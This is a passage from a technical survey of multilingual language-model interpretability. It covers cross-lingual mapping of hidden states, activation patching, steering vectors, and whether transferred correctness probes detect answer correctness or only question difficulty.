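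PR = (Σ σᵢ²)² / Σ σᵢ⁴

PR equals the number of directions when the variance is spread evenly over them, and falls towards 1 as it concentrates in a single direction.

| | Effective dimensionality, before | After projection | PR, before | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, projected into Khmer's space | 116 | 87 | 26.3 | 19.3 |
| Khmer, projected into English's space | 103 | 97 | 15.9 | 18.1 |

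English and Khmer hidden states both lose dimensions when projected into the other language's space. In each direction, the projected states have about 84% as many dimensions as the target language's own hidden states (87 of 103 and 97 of 116). Least-squares maps generally have this effect, because their output contains only what one language's hidden states can predict about the other's. The figures therefore don't show that Khmer's space is especially good at removing noise, or that the lost directions were irrelevant to premises.

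A simpler explanation follows from the algebra. Applying the Khmer probe to projected English questions amounts to fitting a new English probe to the Khmer probe's scores. If the model represents English questions more clearly than Khmer ones, this English probe should perform better on English than the Khmer probe does on Khmer, even if the projection removes no noise.

### Fewer examples than dimensions

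A hidden state in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers, so W has about 12.8 million entries. The 480 translated pairs give only 1.7 million equations, so infinitely many matrices fit them perfectly. This would generally be true even if we scrambled the pairs. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the map has captured how the languages correspond, and only new questions can test that.

The pseudo-inverse gives the smallest of these matrices, which deletes every direction absent from the training data. Ahmad and colleagues illustrate this with two target states, (−1, 2, 0) and (−1, −2, 0), whose English counterparts are (2, 1, 0) and (−2, 1, 0). Least squares maps both correctly, but it would map a new state such as (−1, 2, 5) to (2, 1, 0), losing the 5. A rotation that fits the same two pairs can give (2, 1, 5).

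Their own method, RoSh, combines such a rotation with a mean shift. If A and B are the centred hidden states of the target language and English, it solves

R = argmin ‖AR − B‖² subject to RᵀR = I

The condition RᵀR = I allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve all lengths and angles. If the singular value decomposition of AᵀB is UΣVᵀ, the solution is R = UVᵀ. With fewer pairs than dimensions, R isn't unique either, but it removes no information.

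The researchers also tested RoSh on the models' own verdicts instead of a transferred probe. Eight models judged 1,500 factual claims TRUE or FALSE in eight languages, and the researchers changed the hidden states at up to three layers while each model ran. They fitted the maps on 750 claims and tested them on the rest. The table shows the average AUROC for languages other than English.

| Change to the hidden states | AUROC |
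|---|---|
| None | .820 |
| Rotation and shift | .853 |
| Unconstrained linear map | .786 |
| Random rotation | .658 |
| Rotation and shift fitted on scrambled pairs | .621 |

The unconstrained map did worse than no change. It deletes directions absent from its training data, but at most 1.7% of a new hidden state lay in those directions, so their loss can't be the main reason. The map also stretches and shrinks the remaining directions, which a rotation cannot do. It probably worked for Xiao and colleagues because a probe uses only one number from the projected state, while a model's later layers use all of it.

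Rotation alone achieved 74% of the full gain and a shift alone 43%. The shift can raise AUROC here because the model's later layers are not linear. In the most extreme case, the AUROC of Llama 3.2 3B's verdicts in Arabic rose from .523 to .841, close to the .871 of a probe trained on Arabic. The researchers used truth labels to choose the layers, so the complete method still requires labels. Also, two thirds of the claims concern only twin cities, shared borders or official languages.

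Rotations keep their advantage with more data, at least for finding translations. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) aligned small models that had each learned a single language. The maps were fitted on about 4,000 sentence pairs, several times the 768 dimensions of a hidden state. With no map, the nearest state belonged to the right translation for 0.2% of new sentences, because nothing in separate training makes models use the same directions. A rotation raised this to 88.7% and an unconstrained map to 81.4%. The unconstrained map came closer to the target states on average, so a smaller average error is a poor reason to prefer a map.

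### Fine-tuning on translated questions

Xiao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to translate SeaRefuse questions, for instance from Khmer into English, without giving them answers or saying which questions were unanswerable. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average accuracy of the premise probes at the best layer rose by 2.3 points to 88%. In Llama 3.1 8B, training on Khmer–Thai or Lao–English pairs raised accuracy in the upper layers by more than ten points. Before the training, transfer had peaked in Llama's middle layers and weakened in the final ones, so the training may have brought the languages closer together in those final layers.

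On SeaRefuse itself, Khmer–English training hardly changed the probes' accuracy in English, Indonesian, Thai or Vietnamese (a difference of one to five questions each). Accuracy in Chinese rose by 2.3 points, or 28 of 1,200 questions, although the training didn't include Chinese. Accuracy in Thai had been about equally low, so room to improve alone doesn't explain the gain in Chinese.

They call this a "self-defense" mechanism. They hypothesize that unanswerable questions in a weak language activate safety mechanisms tied to the model's strongest languages, which for Qwen include Chinese. No experiment tests this hypothesis. If it is right, the Chinese gain should disappear when the model learns to translate only answerable questions. If the gain remains, practice in translation is the more likely cause.

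### Aligning a correctness probe

Applying these methods to correctness is harder because the share of correct answers differs between languages. Suppose the probe scores correct answers +1 and wrong ones −1 in both languages, so no correction is needed. If the model is right half the time in the source language and 10% of the time in the target language, the average scores are 0 and −.8. Mean shifting would add .8 to every target score and raise the probe's confidence in wrong answers from .27 to .45. The probe would become overconfident because the shift removes a gap caused by the model's lower accuracy in the target language, not by a difference in how the two languages are represented.

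Projection has a similar problem. If it were fitted on the model's French and Japanese answers to the same questions, the resulting Japanese probe would predict whether the model was right in French. On MKQA, the two labels must often disagree, since Llama answers 27% of questions correctly in French and 14% in Japanese. A rotation fitted on ordinary translated sentences would avoid pairing correct answers with wrong ones, though it might not suit the last token of an answer. Qwen3's Japanese answers on MKQA would be a good test, because alignment could recover up to .23 AUROC for the French probe.

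## Does the shared space help produce correct answers?

A probe only reads hidden states, so its success in several languages can't show that a model needs the shared space to answer well. Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can you map it to English?* by intervening in the model. When Llama 3.1 8B answered a question correctly in English but failed in another language, its middle-layer states for the two versions tended to be less alike. Copying the English state into the failed run often corrected the answer.

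These results support the claim that correct answers depend on reaching the shared space. That claim is independent of whether the space contains a signal of correctness. A model might need the shared space to work out that the capital of Australia is Canberra, yet have nothing there that distinguishes this answer from a wrong guess. Or it might represent uncertainty the same way in every language but work out the answers separately in each.

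### An alignment score for single questions

The alignment score of Kargaran and colleagues gives one number for a whole language. To compare individual questions, Ravisankar and colleagues designed the Discriminative Alignment Index (DALI), which uses a question's answer options. They join each option i to the passage and take the hidden state of the last token at a given layer, once in English (eᵢ) and once in the other language (fᵢ). Then

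DALI = 1 if c(eᵢ, fᵢ) > c(eᵢ, fⱼ) for all i ≠ j, and 0 otherwise

where c is cosine similarity. In their example, the passage is "I am a cat" and the possible endings are "Meow!" and "Woof!". Suppose the similarities at some layer are as follows.

| | Je suis un chat. Miaou! | Je suis un chat. Ouaf! |
|---|---|---|
| I am a cat. Meow! | .86 | .81 |
| I am a cat. Woof! | .80 | .84 |

Each English version is closest to its own translation, so DALI is 1. The score shows only that the model distinguishes the two endings in a similar way in both languages, and it doesn't depend on which ending is right.

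With only two options, a question would pass by luck one time in four if the similarities were random. A stricter version, DALIst, also requires each translation pair to be more similar than the two endings are within either language. The cat question would fail DALIst if its two English endings had a similarity of .93. At layer 14, 92.9% of the Hindi story questions passed DALI, but only 64.9% passed DALIst. One question that passed DALI but not DALIst is about a medical student who fails a test by one point and keeps studying. Llama chooses correctly between "she gave up" and "she passed the test" in English but not in Hindi.

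The researchers also applied Kargaran and colleagues' score to the passages alone. A passage counts as aligned if it is closer to its translation than to any other passage in the benchmark.

### Questions the model gets right only in English

Ravisankar and colleagues split the questions that Llama answered correctly in English by whether it also answered them correctly in the other language. They used three benchmarks: Belebele (reading comprehension with four options), XStoryCloze (choosing a story's ending) and XCOPA (causes and effects). They compared the two groups on three measures of alignment for each of 11 combinations of language and benchmark, making 33 comparisons, each at the layer where alignment was highest overall.

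Aligned questions made up a larger share of the successes than of the failures in 30 of the 33 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The table shows the results for Belebele, which has 900 questions. The last two columns give the difference, in percentage points, between the share of successes that are aligned and the share of failures that are aligned. The column for questions answered correctly only in the other language is derived from the accuracies in the paper.

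| Language | Correct in both | Only in English | Only in this language | DALI difference | Passage difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 608 | 115 | 40 | 5.1 | 11.9 |
| German | 586 | 137 | 44 | 6.8 | 14.4 |
| Hindi | 466 | 257 | 33 | 8.3 | 6.8 |
| Italian | 575 | 148 | 49 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| Portuguese | 614 | 109 | 41 | 0.3 | 7.2 |
| Spanish | 588 | 135 | 47 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Thai | 482 | 241 | 17 | 3.9 | 2.5 |

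Eight of the 33 comparisons are significant, while chance alone would produce one or two. However, the three measures use the same questions, so they are not independent. Five of the eight significant results are in Hindi. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 23 8B, which the researchers tested in more languages, gave similar results.

The paper describes the association as strong, but the differences are too small for alignment to identify many failures. For a score that can only be 0 or 1, counting ties as half,

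AUROC = ½ + ½ (share aligned among successes − share aligned among failures)

The largest difference, 14.4 points for German passages, corresponds to an AUROC of only .57, and the largest DALI difference to .54. Kyriakou and colleagues' transferred probes mostly scored above .70, though on different questions. Combining several layers might make alignment more informative, but an application would still need an English translation of every question to compute alignment.

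A poor translation could also produce the association. If the Hindi version of a passage leaves out a detail, its hidden state will differ from the English one and the model may choose the wrong option, even if it processes Hindi well. Difficult questions could have the same effect. These objections are why researchers change the hidden states directly.

### Copying English states into failed runs

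For this experiment, Ravisankar and colleagues used activation patching, as Dumas and colleagues did for single words. They ran Llama twice on each question with lettered options, once in English, where it answered correctly, and once in the language where it failed. They then copied one token's hidden state from the English run into the same layer of the failed run and let the remaining layers run. A failure "flips" if the letter of the correct option becomes the most likely answer.

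They tried this with the last and second-to-last tokens of the prompt. On the 148 Italian failures in Belebele, copying the last token's English state had little effect in the first 15 layers. The share of answers that flipped rose sharply from layer 16 and reached nearly 100% at the last layer. That final result is trivial, because a model given the English state at its last layer gives the English answer.

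Copying the second-to-last token started to work at layer 14 and became much less effective in the late layers, because by then the last token has already received the information used for the answer from the tokens before it.

### Why the experiment needs a control

A flip can occur without involving the meaning of the question. Near the end of the prompt, the English state may already contain the instruction "answer B". Copying that state would correct any failure whose right answer is B, even if the model had learned nothing about the passage.

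Ravisankar and colleagues therefore repeated the patching with unrelated English questions that had the same correct letter. In their example, they copy a state from a question about who painted *The Persistence of Memory* into a failed French run on a question about a dog. The correct answer to both is B. If patching from an unrelated question works as well as patching from the matching one, the copied state may contain only the letter.

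At layer 14, with the second-to-last token, the matching English question flipped 102 of the 148 Italian failures (68.9%). The paper reports a difference of 41.2 percentage points from the control, so unrelated questions flipped 41 failures (27.7%). At least 61 failures therefore flip only with the matching question, and the number is higher if some flip only with the unrelated one.

The control's 27.7% is close to the 25% expected from choosing a letter at random. At this layer, the copied state probably contains little information about the letter and mostly disturbs the original decision. The other languages also had a few middle layers in which the matching question worked much better than the control.

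This is good evidence that Llama can use a middle-layer state from an English run to answer an Italian question. The state must contain information about that particular question in a form the later layers can use in either language.

Ravisankar and colleagues go further and conclude that misalignment in the middle layers is primarily responsible for the failures. But the copied state comes from a run that has solved the problem, and it replaces a state from a run that hasn't. If the model misread one Italian word early on, its middle-layer state would differ from the English one, and copying the English state could correct the answer. The misread word would then have caused both the misalignment and the wrong answer.

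States from correct French runs would help distinguish between these explanations. If they corrected as many Italian failures as English states do, the failed runs would be missing the solution, and English would have no special role. The researchers compared each language only with English.

The flip rates also overstate what patching could achieve in practice. The experiment includes only questions that the model is known to answer correctly in English and incorrectly in the other language. Applying the patch to every Italian question would also change answers that were already right.

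### Confidence after the correction

Ravisankar and colleagues also measured the entropy of the model's probabilities for the answer letters after its answer flipped. Entropy is lower when the model is more certain, and it is 0 when one letter has all the probability. On French Belebele questions, entropy was lower after a flip caused by the matching English question than after one caused by an unrelated question. The matching state therefore shifts probability more clearly toward the correct letter.

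Lower entropy on the questions that flip from wrong to correct doesn't establish better calibration, because more confidence in a correct answer is always an improvement. Calibration depends equally on the questions that remain wrong after patching. If their entropy also falls, the model becomes more certain of its errors.

### Right answers lost on the way out

*Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) examines why models give inconsistent facts in different languages. It adds to the evidence that a model can reach the right answer in the shared space of its middle layers and then fail to convert it into the language of the question. For example, a model could identify Canberra internally and still write another city's name in Urdu.

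The patching experiment could not detect such failures because its answers were the same Latin letters in every language. These failures matter more for open-ended questions such as those in MKQA, where a correctness signal formed in the middle layers before the model starts to write could indicate a right answer that never appears in the text. A probe on the last answer token has a better chance of detecting the error because that token's hidden state can contain information about what the model has written.

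### Larger models depend less on the shared space

Some models also seem to reach correct answers without staying close to the shared space. In Gemma 2 9B, hidden states for the same questions in different languages mostly overlap between layers 18 and 38 when plotted along their main directions of variation. In Gemma 2 27B, they overlap only partly, between layers 14 and 26, and cluster more tightly by language. Yet larger models are better at retrieving knowledge across languages. They may have enough capacity to store a fact separately in several languages, which would let them answer a Spanish question without the representation used for English.

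The plots can't show how separate the computations are, because a larger difference between the languages' mean representations would also produce distinct clusters, even if every direction for meaning or correctness stayed the same.

Steering gives some further evidence. Averaging the difference between English and, for example, Yoruba hidden states over 50 translated questions gives a vector that points from Yoruba towards English. Adding such vectors in the middle layers makes Gemma 2 2B more accurate and brings its ranking of the answer options closer to its ranking in English. Multiplying the vector by 2 to 3 gives the greatest gain. On Belebele, languages with little training text benefit most if they use the Latin script.

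Larger models benefit less from this kind of steering. In Qwen 2.5 32B, it can make answers more consistent with English but less accurate. The vector may move the model away from useful knowledge it has in the other language, but a large vector can also damage a hidden state in other ways. Larger models are also more accurate to begin with, which leaves less room for improvement.

*Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) reports gains from a similar method when the prompt contains solved examples. The method computes vectors from the differences between hidden states in English and a target language. Adding these vectors to the model's hidden states improves accuracy across three datasets, 19 languages and three models. Vectors computed on one dataset also work on others, and vectors computed for one language work on related languages. The gains show that the location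 of the hidden states matters, but the vectors encode differences between languages and don't indicate whether a particular answer is right.

### Steering with a direction from another language

No published experiment seems to have steered a model in one language with a truthfulness direction learned in another. Neither Kyriakou and colleagues, who studied correctness, nor Civelli and colleagues, who studied difficulty, tried this kind of cross-lingual steering.

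The closest design, from *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026), uses probes that distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 17 languages. The researchers tested each probe on the other 16 languages, then added its direction to the model's hidden states while the model read those languages. They checked whether this strengthened the model's preference for the grammatical sentence more than adding a random vector of the same size did.

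Over the 272 ordered pairs of languages, probe accuracy fell as the languages became less similar in structure, with a correlation of −.66. Steering also worked, but its effect did not follow structural similarity in the same way. How well a probe transfers is therefore a poor guide to how well its direction will steer. Marks and Tegmark found a similar mismatch within English, where two probes with similar accuracy had very different effects on the model's verdicts. If correctness behaves like grammaticality, the French probe's direction could still affect Qwen3's behaviour in Japanese, despite the probe's weak result on Japanese answers.

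Four of the 17 grammar probes performed at or below chance in their own language. Poor transfer from these probes is not evidence about whether two languages share a direction, because the probes had not found a useful one.

Directions for style can also transfer between languages. In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026), directions learned in one language made models produce more metaphors, idioms, irony or sarcasm in others. The average score for figurative output rose from 12.1% to 20.4%, with gains in 23 of 24 model-language combinations. In English, Spanish and German, directions from other languages often worked as well as the language's own, but in Bengali they were consistently weaker. As with correctness probes, some languages were better as sources and others as targets.

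These experiments make it plausible that a correctness direction could also work across languages. But steering a model towards correct answers can't supply a fact it lacks, a limit that doesn't apply when steering it to write metaphors.

### What forced alignment could remove

Ravisankar and colleagues warn that steering other languages towards English might inflate the model's confidence and erase valuable local knowledge, but they leave testing both possibilities to future work.

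Belebele would be a poor test for lost knowledge. Llama answered 177 of its questions incorrectly in English and got 49 of those (28%) right in Italian, about what it would get by guessing among four options. There is little sign that the model knew anything in Italian that it didn't also know in English, which is unsurprising because each question comes with a passage containing the information needed to answer it. Detecting a loss would require questions that the model answers reliably only in Italian, for instance some about Italian institutions.

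A model's answers can differ between languages without any of them being wrong. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (Manev, 2026) studied facts with more than one valid answer, such as the nationality of someone with dual citizenship. Models often favour different answers depending on the language of the question. Moving every language towards English would make their answers more consistent by removing valid ones.

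Manev steered in the opposite direction, making Gemma 3 12B answer English questions more as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. The steering vectors came from English prompts that contrasted the answer preferred in English with the one preferred in the other language. They therefore encode a preference between answers, and the experiment doesn't test whether a direction learned in one language works in another.

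Steering brought the distribution of answers closer to the target language's in eight of nine tests, which covered three languages and three ways of choosing the contrasting answers. In the other test, the distance for Spanish rose slightly, from .423 to .433. German and Spanish worked best with strong steering in late layers, so the vectors may mainly affect the choice of answer near the output. Asking the model to take the perspective of someone from the target culture also helped in eight of nine tests and was the best method overall, so the knowledge behind the target language's answers was already available in English. Manev warns that steering can degrade the model's knowledge.

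To test the correctness signal and the risk of inflated confidence together, researchers could copy English states into both successful and failed Italian runs, then apply an Italian correctness probe to the finished answers. If the probe's score rises only when an answer becomes correct, the signal tracks the change in correctness. If the score also rises when an answer stays wrong, the English state has made the model look more reliable without improving its answer.

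## Does the probe read correctness or only how easy the question is?

A question that is easy in French tends to be easy in Spanish too. A probe trained on French answers could therefore rank Spanish answers well just by detecting easy questions, without using any information about the answers. This is the main alternative to the idea that languages share a correctness signal. It could explain results on MKQA and Global-MMLU because both datasets contain the same questions in every language.

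Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions right in French and 25 in Spanish, including 20 that it gets right in both.

| | Right in Spanish | Wrong in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Right in French | 20 | 10 |
| Wrong in French | 5 | 65 |

Now give each Spanish answer a score of 1 if the model got the question right in French, and 0 otherwise. The score is 1 for 80% of the correct Spanish answers and 13% of the wrong ones. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is

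½ + ½ (.80 − .13) = .83

This score is computed without the Spanish answers, yet it does as well as the French probe of Kyriakou and colleagues, which had an AUROC of .82 on Qwen3's Spanish MKQA answers.

A real probe can only estimate which French answers were right. On new French questions, its AUROC was also .82, which is .32 above chance. If its scores depended only on whether the French answer was right, its margin over chance in Spanish would be .67 of that, for an AUROC of .5 + .67 × .32, or .71. The measured Spanish AUROC of .82 is higher, but a probe that detects difficulty could reach it. The questions that the model gets right in both languages are probably the easiest, so such a probe would score them highest and could do equally well in French and Spanish.

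### Translations of training questions

The French probe was trained on about 3,650 MKQA questions. Its direction v has 4,096 entries, enough to fit almost any labels on that many questions, although the penalty on large values limits this. If the test set included the Spanish version of a training question, the probe's output could reflect a memorized label for whether the French answer was right.

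Kyriakou and colleagues do not make clear whether they split each language independently. If they did, about 70% of the Spanish test questions would be translations of French training questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports that a similar mistake inflated an earlier paper's results. In that paper, several examples came from each source item, and a random split put some of them in the training set and others in the test set.

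Leakage would help the transferred French probe but not the oracle probe, which is trained on separate questions in the test language. At the last query token, the French probe beats the oracle in eight of the 20 combinations of model, dataset and new language. On Llama's Spanish MKQA questions, it scores .64 and the oracle scores .60. At the last answer token, it beats the oracle in only two combinations, each by .01. Leakage could produce this pattern, because a translated question should be easiest to recognise before the answers diverge. However, Llama also gets slightly more questions right in French than in Spanish, so the French probe had more correct answers in its training data.

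### What the answer adds

The table shows the French probe's AUROC averaged over the five new languages.

| | Last query token | Last answer token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, MKQA | .67 | .74 |
| Qwen3, Global-MMLU | .67 | .73 |
| Llama 3.1, MKQA | .67 | .76 |
| Llama 3.1, Global-MMLU | .69 | .75 |

The AUROC is higher after the answer than before it in 19 of the 20 combinations, which is evidence that the probe doesn't rely on the question alone. But about 70% of the final margin over chance is already present before the model writes anything, and the rest may not come from correctness. By the last answer token, the model has had more steps to process the question, so its hidden state may represent difficulty more clearly. The hidden state may also contain the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

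Familiarity could explain part of the signal before the answer. Models tend to know more about famous people and places, and these are famous in many languages. Kyriakou and colleagues report a sequence likelihood at the last query token, presumably the probability of the question's own words, since there is no answer yet. On MKQA, its AUROC in the new languages averages .63 for Qwen3 and .60 for Llama, without any training. Its margin over chance is most of the French probe's margin at the same token. On Global-MMLU, it averages only .53 and .55, so familiar wording explains much less there. One could test the effect of fame by comparing questions about equally well-known people.

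### Question types, answer length and the judge

Of the 5,237 MKQA questions in the experiment, 3,347 ask for a named entity, 943 for a date, 512 for a number and 435 for a short phrase. Date and number questions have their own instructions in the prompt, so the type is easy to read from the hidden states in any language. Suppose Qwen3 got 22% of the entity and phrase questions right in French but only 8% of the date and number questions, consistent with its overall accuracy of 18%. A score based only on question type would then have an AUROC of .59, and it would transfer to any language where accuracy differed by type in the same way.

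The type of question might explain some of the poor transfer to Japanese. Before the model answers an MKQA question, an oracle probe predicts correctness better in Japanese than in any other language. Its AUROC in Japanese is .78 for Qwen3, compared with .69 to .73 in the other languages, and .73 for Llama, compared with .60 to .68. On Global-MMLU, where every question has the same instructions, Japanese doesn't stand out.

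One possible reason is that the GPT judge often rejected correct Japanese answers. Such errors can help an oracle probe if they are systematic. For example, if the judge wrongly rejected names more often than dates, a probe trained on Japanese could learn to predict its verdicts from the type of question, which a probe trained on French could not. Measuring the AUROC separately for each question type would test this.

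Errors that the judge makes in every language have the opposite effect. If a reference answer is too narrow, the judge may reject a correct answer in all six languages, and a probe that learns which questions this affects will transfer well across them. Native speakers checked the judge and found that it recognised 62% of correct answers in Japanese, the lowest rate, and 86% in English, the highest.

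Answer length can also be a strong clue to correctness. On the GSM8K maths problems, Kirin predicted correctness with an AUROC of .69 from three measures of length alone, compared with .75 from hidden states. The answers in *Shared Doubt* have at most ten words, so their length varies less, but it could still help distinguish a one-word name from a hedged sentence. The study has no length baseline.

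### Control tasks and residualisation

A control task keeps the hidden states but replaces the labels with arbitrary ones. A probe that does well on arbitrary labels is exploiting a flaw in the test or has memorised its data, so its score on the real labels should be held to a higher standard than chance. Kirin trained probes on shuffled labels and used them to pick the best of several finished answers. These probes succeeded 33 to 42% of the time, compared with 28% by chance, and Kirin found no explanation for the difference. One probe trained on the real labels succeeded 40% of the time, 12 points above chance but only 6 above its own control.

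A control task could measure leakage in a parallel dataset. Researchers would give each question a random label, shared by all its translations, then train a probe on the French versions and test it on the Spanish test set. If the test questions are new, the AUROC should be about .5. A clearly higher value would mean the probe recognises translations of its training questions.

Residualisation removes the part of each hidden state that a known confound can predict. For prompt length n, researchers fit a straight line to each entry hⱼ of the hidden state and keep the remainder:

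eⱼ = hⱼ − (aⱼ + bⱼ n)

Suppose an entry has the values 1, 4 and 4 for prompts of 100, 200 and 300 tokens. The best-fitting line predicts 1.5, 3 and 4.5, so the remainders are −.5, 1 and −.5. A linear probe trained on such remainders can't use any straight-line relationship with length.

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) studies Qwen3-4B on 444 programming tasks. A linear probe on the last prompt token predicted whether the model's first program would be correct with an AUROC of .881, or .842 after the researchers removed the linear effect of prompt length. Length alone gave .657, so the probe evidently measures much more than length. However, the study did not remove the effect of difficulty itself, which prompt length does not fully capture because a short prompt can describe a hard problem.

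The multilingual datasets offer a way to separate correctness from ease. For each Spanish answer, one could measure ease as the share of the other five languages in which the model answered the question correctly, then remove its effect from the hidden states. If the correctness signal remained, that would be good evidence that it reflects something specific to the Spanish answer. If the signal disappeared, the result would be harder to interpret. A model that has learned a fact well will tend to answer correctly in every language, so removing ease would also remove some of the model's knowledge.

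### Two answers to the same question

Comparing several answers to the same question keeps difficulty fixed, so there is no need to measure it. The AUROC values in *Shared Doubt* don't include such comparisons, because each model answered each question only once in each language.

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) studies correctness signals in code. Two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote ten programs for each problem in Python, C++ and Java. The researchers ran tests to find out which programs were correct, then asked each model whether its program was correct and trained probes on the hidden state just before it replied. They kept all versions of a problem in the same data split, so no probe was tested on a problem it had been trained on.

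When the programming language changed, the probe's AUROC fell from .88 to .79 for Qwen3-Coder and from .86 to .69 for gpt-oss. These figures compare correct with wrong programs across all problems, and only about one pair in 200 comes from the same problem. When only programs for the same problem were compared, the AUROC after the language change was between .58 and .64 for every method and both models. Most of what transferred was therefore the ability to recognise problems that the model tends to fail.

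The gpt-oss results also show that a signal about individual programs can exist without transferring to another language. Within one programming language, the trained methods reached .69 to .78 on programs for the same problem, but they lost this advantage in a new language. If the same is true of French and Japanese, an oracle probe could read correctness while the transferred probe mostly reads how easy the question is.

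The comparison within problems is harder because it includes only problems that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, and because programs for the same problem can be nearly identical. Even a probe that reads correctness would probably have a lower AUROC on this comparison. Programming languages are also an imperfect substitute for natural languages, and these probes use a prompt that explicitly asks about correctness.

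Kirin found better results when comparing answers to the same question in Ouro-RLTT, a small English reasoning model. The model had to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown, given some facts and rules. The probe used the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, and the test included only cases where the model had not yet stated an answer. On the first set of questions, the probe's AUROC was .758, compared with .515 for the model's token probabilities.

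Much of that lead depended on difficulty. On a second set of 1,164 questions, Kirin added facts about each question to the comparison, such as proof length and the number of rules. With these facts, the token probabilities reached .681 and the hidden states .683. Using everything together gave .734, but the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Yet when Kirin compared a correct and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the correct one higher in 74% of 73 pairs. Token probabilities and question facts picked the correct one in 52%, about chance. Difficulty can't explain this result, but how early the answer appears might. In most pairs, the wrong answer came earlier in the text, and the probe did well mainly on those. A simple classifier based on the words of the prompt and the first 48 tokens also chose correctly in 75% of pairs, so the text alone was enough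 to do about as well. The probe was right in 53% of pairs on GSM8K and 57% on another version of Ouro, neither clearly better than chance.

### Transfer between kinds of task

A probe may succeed on a new kind of task because it reads how difficult the questions are, although researchers often treat such success as evidence that it reads correctness or truth itself. Within English, probes transfer between some tasks but not others, as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found for trivia probes and *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* found for truth probes.

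Campos and colleagues tested this with two programming benchmarks, one of algorithm puzzles and one of practical tasks that use software libraries. Methods trained on the puzzles predicted correct programs on the practical tasks with an AUROC of .58 to .66. Methods trained on the practical tasks themselves did only slightly better. The researchers attribute most of this transfer to recognising difficult problems.

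They also trained probes to predict whether the model's yes-or-no verdict on a program was right. For Qwen3-Coder, the AUROC of a probe trained on the puzzles dropped from .70 to .48 on the practical tasks. Difficulty is less useful for this prediction, because a model that fails a hard problem may still recognise that its program is wrong. So only the prediction that depends more directly on difficulty transferred.

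A probe might generalise better if it used only the part of the hidden state that controls the verdict. To find this part, Campos and colleagues learned six directions, the columns of a matrix R, and copied a hidden state's position along them from one run into another:

h′ = h₁ + RRᵀ(h₂ − h₁)

Here h₁ is the hidden state being changed and h₂ is the one from the other run. They chose R so that this change would make the first run give the second run's verdict. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe limited to these six directions had an average AUROC of .73 in a new programming language, compared with .67 for a probe on the whole hidden state. Random sets of six directions did no better than the whole state. However, within the same problem, all the trained methods scored about .62, so the six directions mainly helped the probe recognise problems on which the model's verdicts are unreliable. For gpt-oss,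 the six directions had no clear advantage.

### Right in one language and wrong in another

The most direct test uses questions that the same model answers correctly in one language and wrongly in another. A probe that detects only easy questions can't distinguish the correct answer from the wrong one.

Comparing the two scores directly would be unfair if one language's scores are all higher. Suppose the probe's score before the sigmoid, for question q in language L, is

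z(q, L) = f(q) + c(L) + a(q, L)

where f(q) is the question's ease, c(L) is a constant for the language and a(q, L) depends on the particular answer. The difference between French and Spanish is then

D(q) = c(French) − c(Spanish) + a(q, French) − a(q, Spanish)

Ease cancels out of D if the probe responds to it equally strongly in both languages. The constants remain in D, but they are the same for every question. Researchers can therefore test whether D is higher for questions the model gets right only in French than for those it gets right only in Spanish.

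| Question | Right only in | French score | Spanish score | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | French | 1.0 | −.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | French | −.2 | −1.2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | Spanish | .4 | .1 | .3 |

The French score is higher for all three questions, including the one where the French answer is wrong. But D is lowest for that question, so the AUROC of D is 1. If the probe measured only how easy each question is, D would be the same for every question and its AUROC would be .5.

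Kyriakou and colleagues don't report such a test, but their data would allow it. If the model answered 10% of questions correctly only in French and 5% only in Spanish, as in the first example, an MKQA test set of about 780 questions would contain 78 of the first kind and 39 of the second. An AUROC near .5 would have a margin of error of about ±.11. Training several probes, each with a different part of the data held out, would allow all 5,237 questions to be scored and reduce the margin to about ±.04.

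Judging errors would matter more than usual, because a mistake in one language creates a false disagreement. In the human check, the judge recognised 80% of correct French answers and 79% of correct Spanish ones. If its mistakes in the two languages were independent, it would misjudge exactly one of the answers for 6 or 7 of the 20 questions that the model gets right in both. It would detect only about 12 of the 15 real disagreements, so around a third of apparent disagreements would be false. Native speakers would therefore need to check these questions in particular.

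Some real disagreements would also be accidental, because the models in *Shared Doubt* choose their words partly at random and can give different answers to the same question even within one language. Asking each question several times would show which disagreements are stable. Translation errors could cause other disagreements, particularly in Global-MMLU, where the Polish questions come from Google Translate. The test should also include sequence likelihood, because a probe could pick the correct answer of the two just by detecting which one the model found more probable.
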